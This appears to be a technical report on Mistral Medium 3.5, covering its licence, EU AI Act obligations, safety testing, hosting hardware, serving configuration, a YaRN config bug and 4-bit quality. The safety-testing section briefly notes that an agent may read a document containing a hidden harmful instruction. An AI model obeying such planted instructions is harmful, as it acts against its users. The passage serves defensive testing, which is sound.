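| Moonshot's modified MIT | Kimi K2, K2.5 | Show the model's name in any product with over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue |
| Kimi K3 licence | Kimi K3 | Sign an agreement before commercial use if the company sells access to models and its group earns over $20 million in 12 months |

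A bank could build Kimi K3 into its own software without Moonshot's approval, while Mistral's terms would require it to negotiate first.

### A small firm and a subsidiary

A software firm with annual revenue of $9 million, or $750,000 a month, can download Medium 3.5, fine-tune it on old support requests and sell the result. But if it installed the model at a hospital group with monthly revenue of $60 million, the hospital group would be running a modified version itself, so it would need its own agreement with Mistral. The firm should raise this before signing the contract.

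If the firm grows past $20 million a month, it loses its own rights too. Its fallback would be Mistral's API, where Medium 3.5 has been deprecated since October 2026, so the firm might have to change its model and licence at the same time.

The licence doesn't make clear whether an engineering office that earns $3 million a month is over the limit if it belongs to a group that earns $2 billion. In accounting, a company's consolidated revenue includes the businesses it controls but not its parent, which would put the office below the limit. But Mistral probably chose the words "global consolidated" to count whole groups, and the text doesn't define "company". Moonshot avoided this doubt in the Kimi K3 licence by naming the licensee's affiliates.

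The office should assume that the group's revenue counts unless Mistral confirms otherwise in writing. If the parent employs the engineers directly, it is hard to argue that it doesn't, because the limit also applies to the revenue of a user's employer. Read literally, the limit even bars an employee of a large bank from trying the model at home.

### Why open weights are not open source here

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the standard definition of open source, rejects licences that discriminate against particular groups of users. Willison says Devstral 2's licence fails this definition. The OSI also says open weights "differ significantly from Open Source AI" because training code and data are missing, as quoted by IntuitionLabs, a consultancy.

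Large 3 meets the OSI's standard for licences but not its standard for training data, and Medium 3.5 meets neither. Mistral describes Medium 3.5 inconsistently, since its documentation calls the model "open weights" while the model card calls the licence an "open-source license".

Mistral had restricted some of its models long before this licence, which The Decoder presented as a break with the Apache 2.0 terms of Large 3 and Small 4. In 2024 it released the coding model Codestral for non-commercial use only, explaining that fully open releases sometimes failed to contribute to its "success, research, and independence" and that businesses built on its work should pay their fair share. Medium 3.5 is still more open than Medium 3, whose weights Mistral never released.

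A revenue limit makes commercial sense because Mistral pays for training, and a large company that downloads the model for free might otherwise have been a paying customer. TIME (2026) put Mistral's own annualised revenue at $400 million early in the year, or about $33 million a month, which would exceed the limit Mistral set for Devstral 2.

Critics object more to Mistral's claim of openness than to the fee. In December 2025, Liesenfeld (2025) of the European Open Source AI Index, a project that rates how open models are, accused Mistral of "open-washing" with Large 3. The index's entry, *Mistral Large 3*, lists no information on the data used for either stage of training. Liesenfeld argued that nobody can properly evaluate such a model or check whether it complies with the law, and that it draws attention away from projects that do publish their data, such as the Swiss model Apertus.

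Companies can still evaluate the model by testing it on private tasks. Public benchmarks such as SWE-Bench Verified are less reliable for this, because nobody outside Mistral can check for contamination without the training data.

### What the EU AI Act requires of Mistral

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for companies that put general-purpose AI models on the European market. Under the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations. Medium 3.5 would reach that figure after training on about 130 billion tokens, roughly one per parameter, so the Act almost certainly covers it.

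The Act exempts free and open-source models from some of the duties, which European Commission's *General FAQ* sets out.

| Duty | Does the open-source exemption remove it? |
|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Yes |
| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU (non-EU companies only) | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | No |
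| Publish a summary of the training content | No |

To qualify for the exemption, a company must let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model without payment. The Commission rules out licences that require extra permission above a certain number of users. It also treats a model as monetised, and therefore not exempt, if its maker charges for "use over a certain scale".

A revenue limit is not quite the same as a limit on users. Mistral could argue that the Commission's example concerns how widely a product is used, whereas its own limit depends on the company's size. It could add that the guidelines aren't legally binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act.

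This argument would probably fail. The Commission says that, apart from proportionate safety rules, a licence may restrict use only to ensure attribution and redistribution on similar terms. Mistral's limit serves neither purpose, and it denies large companies every right that the exemption requires.

If the exemption doesn't apply, Mistral's only extra work is the two kinds of documentation, because as a French company it needs no EU representative. A company that builds a product on Medium 3.5 could then ask Mistral for information about the model's capabilities and limitations, how to integrate it, and the type and origin of its training data.

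The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but models on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Medium 3 gets this extension, but Medium 3.5, released in April 2026, appears not to. Mistral might dispute that, because the extension covers a model's whole lifecycle and Mistral AI's legal page lists Medium 3.5 as a version within the Medium 3 family. Whether the extension applies would probably depend on whether the two models share their original training.

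Under the 2025 guidelines, the Commission can impose fines from 2 August 2026. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $400 million, 3% is $12 million, so the maximum would be €15 million.

A customer who fine-tunes Medium 3.5 takes on a model provider's duties only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. That would take about a third as many tokens as Mistral used, far more than ordinary fine-tuning uses. Even then, the customer would have to document only the changes.

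### Did training pass 10^25 operations?

The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Its maker must then carry out adversarial tests, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The maker also loses the open-source exemption, whatever the model's licence.

For a large dense model, the Commission estimates training computation as

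operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

The number of tokens at which Medium 3.5 reaches the threshold is therefore

10^25 / (6 × 128 billion) ≈ 13 trillion.

Mistral's model card doesn't give the number of training tokens. The Commission's examples of small language models include some trained on 3.3, 18 and 36 trillion tokens, so Medium 3.5 could plausibly fall on either side of the threshold.

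| Training tokens | Operations for Medium 3.5 |
|---|---|
| 3.3 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| 10 trillion | 7.7 × 10^24 |
| 13 trillion | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| 18 trillion | 1.4 × 10^25 |
| 36 trillion | 2.8 × 10^25 |

The Commission accepts an error of up to 30% in a company's estimate. A company could therefore report 7.7 × 10^24 for a model actually at the threshold.

Mistral had enough hardware to reach 10^25 operations. It used 3,000 H200 GPUs for Large 3, and each can perform about 989 trillion operations per second at the precision the Commission assumes for the similar H100. At half that speed, the cluster would take about 78 days. Mistral may have used a different cluster for Medium 3.5.

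Merging makes the count harder. If a company builds a model from existing weights, the computation that produced those weights counts as well. Suppose Mistral had trained Devstral 2, which has the same text backbone, on 10 trillion tokens and then continued from its weights for another 4 trillion. The total would be

6 × 123 billion × 10 trillion + 6 × 128 billion × 4 trillion ≈ 1.05 × 10^25.

Medium 3.5 would then be just over the threshold, even though its own share was less than a third of the total. The computation used to generate answers as private training data would also count, including for any answers Mistral discarded, but computation used to test the finished model would not.

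In May 2026, Mistral's legal page listed Medium 3.5 as a "General Purpose AI Model", the same label as Medium 3 and Medium 3.1, and did not mention systemic risk. This suggests that Mistral puts the model below the systemic-risk threshold, but the page has no figure to check this against.

A company whose model passes the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks. It can argue that the model is not among the most capable, but the extra duties continue to apply unless the Commission agrees. Mistral would have had a reasonable case, because the model ranked low in the Vals Index at launch.

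### Training data

In December 2025, Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) assessed Mistral for its transparency index, using Medium 3 as the example. Its *Mistral Transparency Report* gave the company zero on each of the first 26 indicators, which cover computing power, energy use and training data, including where the data came from, which languages it contains, who labelled it and what they were paid.

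A figure rounded to one significant digit would have been enough to earn a point for disclosing the amount of data or computation. An equally rough figure for Medium 3.5's training computation would largely settle whether the model exceeds the AI Act's threshold.

Mistral deliberately withholds information about its training data. Stanford CRFM quotes the company's help page: "We do not communicate on our training datasets." Mistral treats both the data and its training methods as proprietary, though it has been more open about individual techniques. Its paper on Magistral, for example, gave the number of mathematics problems it used. The model card for Medium 3.5 describes neither the data nor the training, apart from the new vision encoder.

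The rating covers an older model, and Mistral may have disclosed more to the authorities than to the public. The AI Act requires a training summary whether or not the open-source exemption applies, so customers with copyright concerns should ask Mistral for it.

Mistral is clearer about its customers' data. The terms that Stanford CRFM quotes allowed Mistral to train on data from free subscriptions, Le Chat Pro and Le Chat Student unless the user opted out. It could also use feedback given in Le Chat and material that its moderation system had flagged. A company that intends to enter confidential documents should check the current terms for its subscription. If it hosts the weights itself, the documents never reach Mistral.

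### Safety testing

Mistral has published very little evidence about the safety of Medium 3.5. Its model card reports scores for coding, reasoning and tool use, but none for how often the model refuses dangerous requests, how easily users can talk it out of a refusal, or how it treats different groups of people. Mistral may have run such tests privately.

Mistral AI's documentation page *Model weights* described the company's open models as "not tuned for safety", so that users could set up moderation to suit their own purposes, and recommended adding guardrails. The page predates Medium 3.5, so Mistral may have trained the new model differently. Anyone who hosts the weights should still plan to filter requests and answers themselves.

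The independent scores from Vals AI and Artificial Analysis mainly measure ability. AutomationBench-AA comes closest to a safety test because it penalises forbidden actions, but Medium 3.5's overall score doesn't separate forbidden actions from tasks the model failed to complete.

A company can run its own basic check with one set of requests that the model should refuse in that company's context and another set of similar but legitimate requests that it should answer. A medical service, for example, might pair a request for help with poisoning someone with a question about a safe dose. Running both sets with reasoning effort at "none" and at "high" would show whether the setting changes the model's behaviour. The company should repeat the check after fine-tuning, which can weaken refusals.

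Even if the model refuses all n harmful requests in a test, its true failure rate could be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. For 200 requests, that upper limit is 1.5%, or 15 failures in every 1,000 similar requests. An agent that can send messages or change files needs further tests, because a document it reads may contain a hidden harmful instruction.

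## Working out the hardware needed to host the model

At launch, Mistral AI said Mistral Medium 3.5 could be hosted "on as few as four GPUs", the processors that run most language models. It did not specify which GPUs, or how many users they could serve. The server commands on Mistral's model card use eight. Four common data-centre GPUs are enough to run the model, but they quickly run out of memory when several people work with long documents or agents.

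### Fitting the weights on four cards

Each GPU has its own fast memory, which must hold a share of the weights and of the KV cache for conversations in progress. An NVIDIA H100 has 80 GB, so four have 320 GB.

The model's 128 billion parameters would take 256 GB at 16 bits (two bytes) each, or 128 GB at 8 bits. Mistral published most of them at 8 bits but kept the vision encoder and a few other parts at 16, so one full set of files on Hugging Face comes to about 134 GB. The whole repository takes 267 GB because it contains two copies of the model in different file formats, but a server needs only one.

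Quantisation to 4 bits reduces the weights to about 70 GB, the figure simjnd gave on Hacker News. Actual files can be larger. One 4-bit version, whose developer left several parts at 16 bits, is 74.8 GiB (80 GB).

The table shows how much of the four H100s' memory is left for conversations if the server keeps 10% of the total free for temporary calculations.

| Precision of the weights | Size of the weights | Left for the KV cache |
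|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 256 GB | 32 GB |
| 8 bits, as published | 134 GB | 154 GB |
| 4 bits | 80 GB | 208 GB |

Expanding the published 8-bit weights to 16 bits would waste memory because it adds no information. Fine-tuning needs much more hardware than running the model. NVIDIA tested its fine-tuning recipe on 64 H100s.

### The memory that each conversation needs

For each token, the KV cache stores one key and one value per layer and KV head. Its size is

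2 × layers × KV heads × head size × bytes per number × tokens.

Medium 3.5 has 88 layers and 8 KV heads, and the SGLang guide gives a head size of 128. At 16 bits, each token takes

2 × 88 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 360,448 bytes,

or about 0.36 MB. A conversation that fills the context window of 262,144 tokens takes 94.5 GB, almost three quarters as much as the weights. Storing the cache at 8 bits halves this to 47.2 GB.

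| GPUs | Total memory | Left for the KV cache | Full conversations, 16-bit cache | Full conversations, 8-bit cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × H100 (80 GB) | 320 GB | 154 GB | 1 | 3 |
| 8 × H100 | 640 GB | 442 GB | 4 | 9 |
| 4 × H200 (141 GB) | 564 GB | 374 GB | 3 | 7 |
| 8 × H200 | 1,128 GB | 881 GB | 9 | 18 |

Doubling the number of H100s makes room for four full conversations instead of one, because the extra cards don't have to hold another copy of the weights. Most conversations are shorter than that. The coding job used earlier to compare prices has an average prompt of 50,000 tokens, which takes 18 GB of memory, so four H100s could hold eight such jobs at once.

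Two real installations agree with the formula. According to vLLM's recipe, a single AMD MI300X, which has 192 GB, cannot start the model with the full context window but can with 131,072 tokens. By the formula, the weights and cache need 228 GB in the first case and 181 GB in the second. The other installation is described in *Performance report*, a post on NVIDIA's developer forum by the owner of a DGX Spark, a small NVIDIA desktop computer with 128 GB of memory. The owner had room for 89,504 tokens in an 8-bit cache, which takes 16 GB by the formula. The cache and the 4-bit weights together come to almost exactly the 75% of memory that the owner had allowed the server.

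### Is the four-GPU claim true?

Mistral's claim holds for H100s, but fewer cards can be enough if they are newer. The SGLang guide specifies four H100s or H200s but only two of NVIDIA's later Blackwell cards. vLLM's recipe allows two MI300X cards, though it recommends eight H200s. By the arithmetic above, two H200s could also hold the weights and one full conversation.

Four gaming cards can also run the model. The developer of the 80 GB version ran it on four RTX 5090s with 32 GB each and handled prompts of at least 150,000 tokens by compressing the KV cache to 4 bits. NVIDIA (2026) published a 4-bit version with a sample command for four GPUs and a limit of 196,608 tokens.

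Spheron's *Mistral Medium 3.5 GPU Requirements* (2026) calls eight GPUs unnecessary headroom at double the hourly cost of four. Spheron rents out GPUs, so it has no obvious interest in recommending fewer. But its sample command for four H100s limits conversations to 65,536 tokens and stores the cache at 8 bits. A team that needs several long conversations at once has good reason to pay for H200s or for eight cards.

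### Why memory bandwidth limits a single user's speed

To produce one token, a dense model uses every weight once, and the processor has to fetch each weight from memory first. With only one user, the fetching takes longer than the calculation. The speed therefore cannot exceed

tokens per second = memory bandwidth / size of the weights.

On Hacker News, parsimo2010 calculated the maximum generation speed for a desktop computer with a memory bandwidth of 256 GB/s. With 70 GB of weights, the computer can produce at most 256 / 70 ≈ 3.7 tokens per second. Adding memory doesn't raise this limit unless the memory is also faster.

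Several GPUs can read separate shares of the weights at the same time, so their bandwidths add up. BestHub's *How SGLang Boosted LLM Inference on H800 GPUs to 420 Tokens/s* gives 3.35 TB/s for the H800, the export version of the H100 with the same bandwidth. Four of either card reach 13.4 TB/s. The figure for eight B200s comes from SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*.

| Machine | Bandwidth | Weights | Maximum for one user |
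|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop with a Strix Halo chip | 256 GB/s | 70 GB | 3.7 tokens per second |
| Mac with an M5 Max chip | 614 GB/s | 70 GB | 8.8 |
| Mac with an M3 Ultra chip | 819 GB/s | 70 GB | 11.7 |
| 4 × H100 | 13,400 GB/s | 128 GB | 105 |
| 8 × B200 | 64,000 GB/s | 128 GB | 500 |

Real speeds are lower. The owner of the DGX Spark, which has about the same bandwidth as the Strix Halo desktop, got around 2 tokens per second. Speculative decoding, in which a small helper model guesses several tokens and the large one checks them together, raised this to between 7 and 9. This technique can exceed the bandwidth limit because it produces more than one token each time the weights are read.

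Long conversations also slow the model down, because it reads the KV cache for every new token. With a full context window, the limit on four H100s falls from 105 to about 60 tokens per second. Artificial Analysis measured Mistral's own API at 145 tokens per second, so Mistral must be using faster hardware, more cards or speculative decoding.

The model can process a prompt's tokens together, so the speed of this step depends more on computing power than on bandwidth. On the DGX Spark, a prompt of about 3,000 tokens still took 16 seconds. At that rate, an agent's opening prompt of 20,000 tokens would take 105 seconds to process before the reply began.

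### Serving many users at once

A server can use each reading of the weights to produce one token for every active conversation. This is called batching. If n users each have a KV cache of size K, the weights have size W and the bandwidth is B, then

speed per user ≤ B / (W + n × K), and total speed ≤ n × B / (W + n × K).

Suppose each conversation on the four H100s has 10,000 tokens and a 16-bit cache, so K is 3.6 GB.

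| Conversations | Memory read per step | Maximum speed for each user | Maximum total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132 GB | 102 tokens per second | 102 tokens per second |
| 8 | 157 GB | 85 | 684 |
| 32 | 243 GB | 55 | 1,762 |
| 42 | 279 GB | 48 | 2,014 |

With 32 users instead of one, each waits about twice as long, but the server produces 17 times as much text. The memory is full at 42 conversations, so on a shared server it limits total output as well as the length of conversations.

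vLLM's recipe includes a measured test on MI300X cards, with up to 32 conversations at a time. Each had 1,024 tokens of input and 1,024 of output.

| GPUs | Total output | Speed for each user |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 438 tokens per second | 18 tokens per second |
| 2 | 530 | 22 |
| 4 | 729 | 30 |
| 8 | 915 | 38 |

Going from four cards to eight raised output by only 26%. The cards have to exchange results in every layer, and this takes a larger share of the time as more cards are added. One card reached about half the speed its bandwidth allows, while four reached only about a fifth. A company with many short tasks would do better to run a separate copy of the model on each large card. Eight copies with 32 users each would produce about 3,500 tokens per second, but none of them could handle the longest conversations.

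Spheron cites an outside estimate of 80 to 140 tokens per second for four H100s, without giving the number of users. The upper end is faster than four H100s can serve one user without speculative decoding, but the whole range is low for a busy server. A buyer needs to know the number of simultaneous conversations to interpret any such figure.

### Mixtures of experts need less reading, not always less memory

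Small 4 and Medium 3.5 take up similar amounts of memory. The 4-bit weights of Small 4 came to about 66 GB in *Running Mistral Small 4 (119B MoE) on DGX Spark with SGLang*, another post on NVIDIA's forum. But Small 4 has only 6 billion active parameters, so generating each token requires reading roughly 3.3 GB. On the desktop with 256 GB/s, its limit would be about 77 tokens per second, compared with 3.7 for Medium 3.5.

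Small 4 also needs less memory for conversations. In the forum post, 29 GB of KV cache held around 910,000 tokens, or 32 kilobytes per token. Medium 3.5 needs 180 kilobytes even with an 8-bit cache.

DeepSeek V4 Flash has 284 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active. At 4 bits, its weights would take about 142 GB, slightly more than the 134 GB of weights Mistral published for Medium 3.5. Both models would therefore fit on the same four H100s, but DeepSeek's would need about a tenth of the computation per token.

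Batching narrows the gap in memory reads, because different users' tokens need different experts and a busy server ends up reading most of them. The gap in computation remains, and it matters most for agents, whose tokens are mostly input.

A Hugging Face user, CarouselAether, reported about 30 tokens per second with Medium 3.5 on two RTX Pro 6000 cards. *Qwen 3.5 122B Achieves 198 Tokens/sec on Dual RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell* reports more than six times that speed for a similarly large mixture of experts. The two users may have chosen different settings, so the exact ratio is unreliable.

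### The dispute over a large dense model

Salvatore Sanfilippo, the creator of the database Redis, made the best-known case against Mistral's design on Hacker News, where he writes as antirez. He accepted dense models with a few tens of billions of parameters, such as Qwen3.6-27B. But he argued that a dense model five times that size has to be far better than everything else that fits in the same memory, and that Medium 3.5 was not.

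His example was DeepSeek V4 Flash, which he had compressed to an 86 GB file. On a Mac with an M3 Ultra chip, it processed prompts at 400 tokens per second and generated text at 30. Without speculative decoding, Medium 3.5 could generate at most 12 tokens per second on that machine.

Another commenter, zozbot234, doubted the comparison because Sanfilippo had compressed much of the model to about 2 bits per parameter, and models compressed that far often fail as agents even when they chat well. On his project page, Sanfilippo mentioned only chat and acknowledged that he had done little testing. He replied that the model also worked well as a coding agent. He had applied the strongest compression only to the experts and kept the more sensitive parts, a small share of the weights, at 8 bits. This is one programmer's experience rather than a benchmark, but it shows that the model had been tried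 as an agent.

Defenders of Medium 3.5 pointed to its lower memory use. Kimi K2.5, for example, needs almost 600 GB at 4 bits by simjnd's estimate. NVIDIA's training guide also describes dense models as using less memory, but being slower. A dense model is simpler to serve too, because every card does an equal share of the work, while in a mixture-of-experts model, frequently used experts can overload the cards that hold them.

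One participant in the Hacker News thread argued that many companies are short of memory rather than computing power. They said a cluster of H100s could run four or five copies of Medium 3.5 but only one or two of Kimi K2 or GLM 5. Four copies of the published weights would fit on a server with eight H100s, but each would have only about 10 GB left for its KV cache, enough for 29,000 tokens shared among all its users.

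Others thought low speed was acceptable. notatoad thought an agent that works overnight could be 16 times slower and still be just as useful. Yet the desktop with 256 GB/s, running nonstop at its maximum speed for a month, would write only 9.6 million tokens, which costs $72 through Mistral's API. parsimo2010 preferred a small mixture of experts that wrote about 50 tokens per second on the same machine, since it could make a mistake and try again before Medium 3.5 had finished thinking.

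Sanfilippo had the stronger argument. Medium 3.5 does need far less memory than the largest open models, but so do DeepSeek V4 Flash and Small 4, which also run much faster. DeepSeek's model also has a plain MIT licence and a context window of a million tokens, as Latent Space (2026) reported. According to *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*, the July update raised its score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 from 61.8% to 82.7%. For buyers who want a dense model, Qwen3.6-27B fits on one H100 at 8 bits and reads about a fifth as much data from memory per token as Medium 3.5.

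### When renting GPUs costs less than the API

On 2 November 2026, Spheron charged $9.56 an hour for four H100s and $19.20 for four H200s. A month of 730 hours therefore costs about $6,980 or $14,020. The following estimate uses the four H100s and makes these assumptions:

- The company pays no licence fee and runs the published 8-bit weights all month.
- A coding job reads 2 million tokens and writes 40,000. Nine tenths of its input comes from the cache, both on the API and on the company's server, so it costs $0.87 on the API.
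- A document job reads 10,000 new tokens and writes 500. It costs $0.019 on the API, or half that in a batch.
- Staff, storage and a backup server cost nothing.

| Work | Jobs per month to break even | Tokens per month | Average output needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding jobs | 8,000 | 16.4 billion | 122 tokens per second |
| Document jobs | 372,000 | 3.9 billion | 71 |
| Document jobs at the API's batch price | 744,000 | 7.8 billion | 142 |

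Four H100s may not manage that many coding jobs. With a 16-bit cache, they can hold eight conversations of 50,000 tokens, which limits their total output to 394 tokens per second. If they reach only a fifth of that limit, as the four MI300X cards did, they produce 79 tokens per second and hosting never breaks even. With an 8-bit cache, 17 conversations fit, and a fifth of the limit is 162 tokens per second. To break even, the server would then have to be busy about 80% of the time, day and night, including the time it spends reading prompts.

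An office team that works 168 hours a month uses a permanent server less than a quarter of the time. Renting the GPUs only during working hours would cut the bill to about $1,600 a month, but the team would still need to keep them just as busy while they run.

Document jobs suit a company's own server better, because they are short, arrive in large numbers and don't benefit from the API's discount on cached input. If the cards can process 10,000 input tokens per second, about a third of their theoretical maximum, the server breaks even when it is busy about a third of the time. It has to be busy about two thirds of the time to break even against the API's batch price.

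The assumption about staff is the least realistic. Two days of an engineer's time a month, at $60 an hour, would add $960 and raise every break-even volume by 14%. A company could also send the work to a cheaper model, such as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, whose API costs $0.12 per coding job. To break even at that price, the four H100s would have to complete about 58,000 jobs a month, which is more than their memory bandwidth allows even with an 8-bit cache. For coding agents, keeping the data in-house is therefore a better reason to host Medium 3.5 than saving money.

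## Serving the weights and noticing a faulty set-up

Mistral recommends serving Medium 3.5 with vLLM and also supports SGLang. Both start the model with one command, but a wrong setting can degrade long sessions even when the server answers short questions well. The files Mistral published in April 2026 contained such an error.

### Starting the model with vLLM

When Mistral released the model, no stable version of vLLM could run it, so the company told users to install the nightly build, which vLLM's developers compile every day. The model also needs at least version 5.4.0 of Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running models, and version 1.11.1 of `mistral_common`, Mistral's library for preparing requests. The installer fetches both.

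A newer version of vLLM isn't always better. The Hugging Face user mbehr90 reports in *Mistral-Medium-3.5-128B — FP8* that versions 0.25 and 0.26 crashed while starting the model on four H100s, but a nightly build worked. In *Behemoth-128B-v3*, flukethoughts ran a fine-tuned version of the model on 0.28.0. Once a version works, it is safest to keep it and test any upgrade on a spare machine.

This command starts the model on four GPUs:

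```
vllm serve mistralai/Mistral-Medium-3.5-128B \
  --tensor-parallel-size 4 --max-model-len 131072 \
  --config_format mistral --load_format mistral --tokenizer_mode mistral \
  --reasoning-parser mistral \
  --enable-auto-tool-choice --tool-call-parser mistral
```

| Option | Effect |
|---|---|
| `--tensor-parallel-size` | Splits every layer across this number of GPUs |
| `--max-model-len` | Sets the longest conversation the server accepts (262,144 tokens if left out) |
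| `--config_format`, `--load_format`, `--tokenizer_mode` | Load Mistral's own files instead of the copies made for Transformers |
| `--reasoning-parser` | Moves the reasoning trace out of the answer into its own field |
| `--enable-auto-tool-choice`, `--tool-call-parser` | Let the model decide when to call a tool, and turn its output into a structured call |

Mistral's sample command also limits the server to 128 conversations at once and 80% of each GPU's memory. mbehr90 advises teams that send images to stay at or below 85%, because the vision encoder needs memory outside the KV cache and crashed the server at 92%. Teams that only use text can leave out the encoder by adding `--language-model-only`, as vLLM's recipe recommends.

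The server accepts requests in the format of OpenAI's API on port 8000. A good first request is the family puzzle from Mistral's documentation, whose answer is 22. With OpenAI's Python library connected to that port as `client`, the request looks like this:

```python
reply = client.chat.completions.create(
    reasoning_effort="high", temperature=0.7, top_p=0.95,
    messages=[dict(role="user", content=puzzle)],
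    model="mistralai/Mistral-Medium-3.5-128B")
print(reply.choices[0].message.reasoning)
print(reply.choices[0].message.content)
```

The first line of output should be the trace and the second the answer. With "none", there should be no trace. A second request should offer the model a simple calculator tool, and the reply should contain a structured call to it.

### The differences with SGLang

SGLang's command is `python -m sglang.launch_server`, with `--model-path` for the model, `--tp` for the number of GPUs and `--context-length` for the longest conversation. It takes the same two parser options but doesn't need `--enable-auto-tool-choice`. Applications must read the trace from `reasoning_content` instead of `reasoning`.

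Mistral's repository has two file layouts. SGLang prefers the one for Transformers, according to its guide. The configuration error was in that layout.

### Connecting Vibe to the local server

Vibe reads its settings from `~/.vibe/config.toml`. The user adds a provider entry with the server's address and `api_style` set to "reasoning", then a model entry with the name the server uses for the model. The file can have only one `active_model` line. After restarting, the user can select the local model in Vibe.

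Mistral's suggested settings turn reasoning on and allow each shell command 20 minutes. They also make Vibe summarise a session when it reaches 168,000 tokens, but the server started by the command above rejects anything over 131,072, so a long session would fail before Vibe summarised it. Lowering `auto_compact_threshold` to about 110,000 avoids this and leaves room for the next reply.

### The wrong number in the Transformers file

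The faulty entry was `mscale_all_dim` in `config.json`, the settings file for Transformers, which was set to 1 instead of 0. Mistral AI corrected the file two days after the release, according to the file history, and pinned a notice dated 1 May to the model's discussion page on Hugging Face. It did not change `params.json`, the settings file in Mistral's own format.

Unsloth's *Mistral 3.5* (2026) traces the problem to the way several programs read the settings for YaRN, the method that extends the model's context window. Unsloth, which makes tools for running and fine-tuning models, worked with Mistral on the correction. Neither company's guide explains how users first noticed the problem.

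Besides adjusting how the model encodes position, YaRN can enlarge the queries and keys, which keeps attention focused when there are many tokens to choose from. sszymczyk, in *Calculation of _mscale during YARN RoPE scaling*, pointed out that another model's code calculates this enlargement as a ratio. Written out, it is

enlargement = (0.1 × mscale × ln s + 1) / (0.1 × mscale_all_dim × ln s + 1),

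where s is the scaling factor, 64 for Medium 3.5. If both settings are 1, the two halves cancel and nothing grows. If `mscale` is 1 and `mscale_all_dim` is 0, the result is about 1.42. Queries and keys both grow by that factor, so the attention scores double. If Medium 3.5 follows this formula with `mscale` at 1, the wrong entry halved every score.

Halved scores do little harm in a short prompt. Suppose one earlier token contains the relevant fact and should score 16, while all the others score 0. Attention weights each token in proportion to e^score, so the relevant token receives the following share.

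| Other tokens in the prompt | Correct score of 16 | Halved score of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | Almost 100% | 91% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 3% |

Real attention is messier, but the example shows why a quick chat would not reveal the fault.

The error also spread to GGUF files, the format that the program llama.cpp uses to run models on personal computers, because conversion copies the entry as `yarn_log_multiplier`. RecViking, in *Mistral Medium 3.5 128B GGUF*, corrected it from 1.0 to 0.0 and warned that older files may still produce poor output in long contexts. Mistral's correction doesn't change files already downloaded or converted, so anyone with a GGUF from the first days should check this value. A model fine-tuned with the wrong entry may be harder to repair, because its weights may have adapted to the wrong scores.

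### A test that would reveal it

For the test, you hide an invented fact, such as "the Lyon archive code is 4817", in ordinary text and ask the model for it. You use texts of 1,000, 10,000, 50,000, 100,000 and 200,000 tokens, and place the fact at four depths in each. If the server's context limit is below 200,000 tokens, you leave out the texts that exceed it. You then send the same 20 requests to Mistral's API, which costs about $2.20 without caching.

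If the local model and the API both find the fact in short texts but only the API finds it in long ones, the local set-up is probably at fault. A milder fault may still let the model find a single fact, so a harder test is worth adding, in which the model has to add up ten invoices scattered through the text. flukethoughts ran a single-fact retrieval test at 740, 9,265 and 18,235 tokens, and the model found the fact each time. This showed that YaRN was working but left more than 90% of the context window untested.

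### Faster output with EAGLE

Mistral also published EAGLE, a two-layer helper model of about 4 GB for speculative decoding. EAGLE drafts tokens and Medium 3.5 checks them in a single pass, as vLLM's *EAGLE3 Speculative Decoding on AMD Instinct GPUs* (2026) describes for a newer version of the method. Medium 3.5 keeps the drafted tokens before the first one it rejects, then adds one of its own. Done correctly, this changes how fast the text is generated but not its quality.

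If the large model accepts each draft with probability a, and the helper drafts k tokens, the expected number of tokens per pass is

1 + a + a² + … + a^k = (1 − a^(k+1)) / (1 − a).

With three drafts and an acceptance rate of 60%, this gives (1 − 0.6⁴) / 0.4 ≈ 2.2 tokens.

SGLang's developers measured 1.72 tokens per pass on four H200s with one request at a time. If that figure includes the large model's own token, the acceptance rate was about 44%. Output was 1.41 times as fast as without EAGLE, rather than 1.72 times, because drafting and checking take time. Drafting more tokens would hardly have helped, since at 44% acceptance even an unlimited number gives only 1.79 tokens per pass.

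Predictable text should gain more from EAGLE. In *Performance report*, the DGX Spark generated about 9 tokens per second on code but 6.9 on a general question. The machine can read the weights only three or four times a second, so the code test must have produced roughly 2.5 tokens per pass. The owner's slower result without EAGLE came from llama.cpp, so the overall gain reflects both EAGLE and the different software.

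In vLLM, this option turns EAGLE on:

```
--speculative-config '{"method": "eagle", "num_speculative_tokens": 3,
  "model": "mistralai/Mistral-Medium-3.5-128B-EAGLE", "max_model_len": 65536}'
```

The last number limits the helper to 65,536 tokens, so long agent sessions may lose the benefit. vLLM's *EAGLE 3.1* (2026) adds that speculative decoding often gets worse with long inputs or unfamiliar system prompts. SGLang's guide suggests leaving EAGLE off on a server with many simultaneous users, where it helps less. SGLang also needs `--dtype bfloat16` with EAGLE, because otherwise the two models use incompatible number formats.

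### What 4-bit weights cost in quality

NVIDIA compared its 4-bit version of Medium 3.5 with the published 8-bit weights, with reasoning on in both cases.

| Test | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (general knowledge) | 82.3% | 82.2% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 76.9% | 76.8% |
| AA-LCR (long documents) | 62.1% | 65.1% |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 42.5% | 42.6% |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 88.9% | 88.8% |
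| IFBench (following instructions) | 70.3% | 69.2% |
| MMMU Pro (questions with images) | 63.4% | 62.8% |

The largest loss is about one point. The three-point gain on long documents is probably chance, since rounding the weights shouldn't make a model better. NVIDIA reduced only the feed-forward steps in most layers to 4 bits and kept attention at 8 bits, so the table doesn't show that every 4-bit file is as good. The table also supplies a mathematics score that was missing from the comparison with Magistral Medium 1.2, which scored 82% on the same test, though a different tester ran it.

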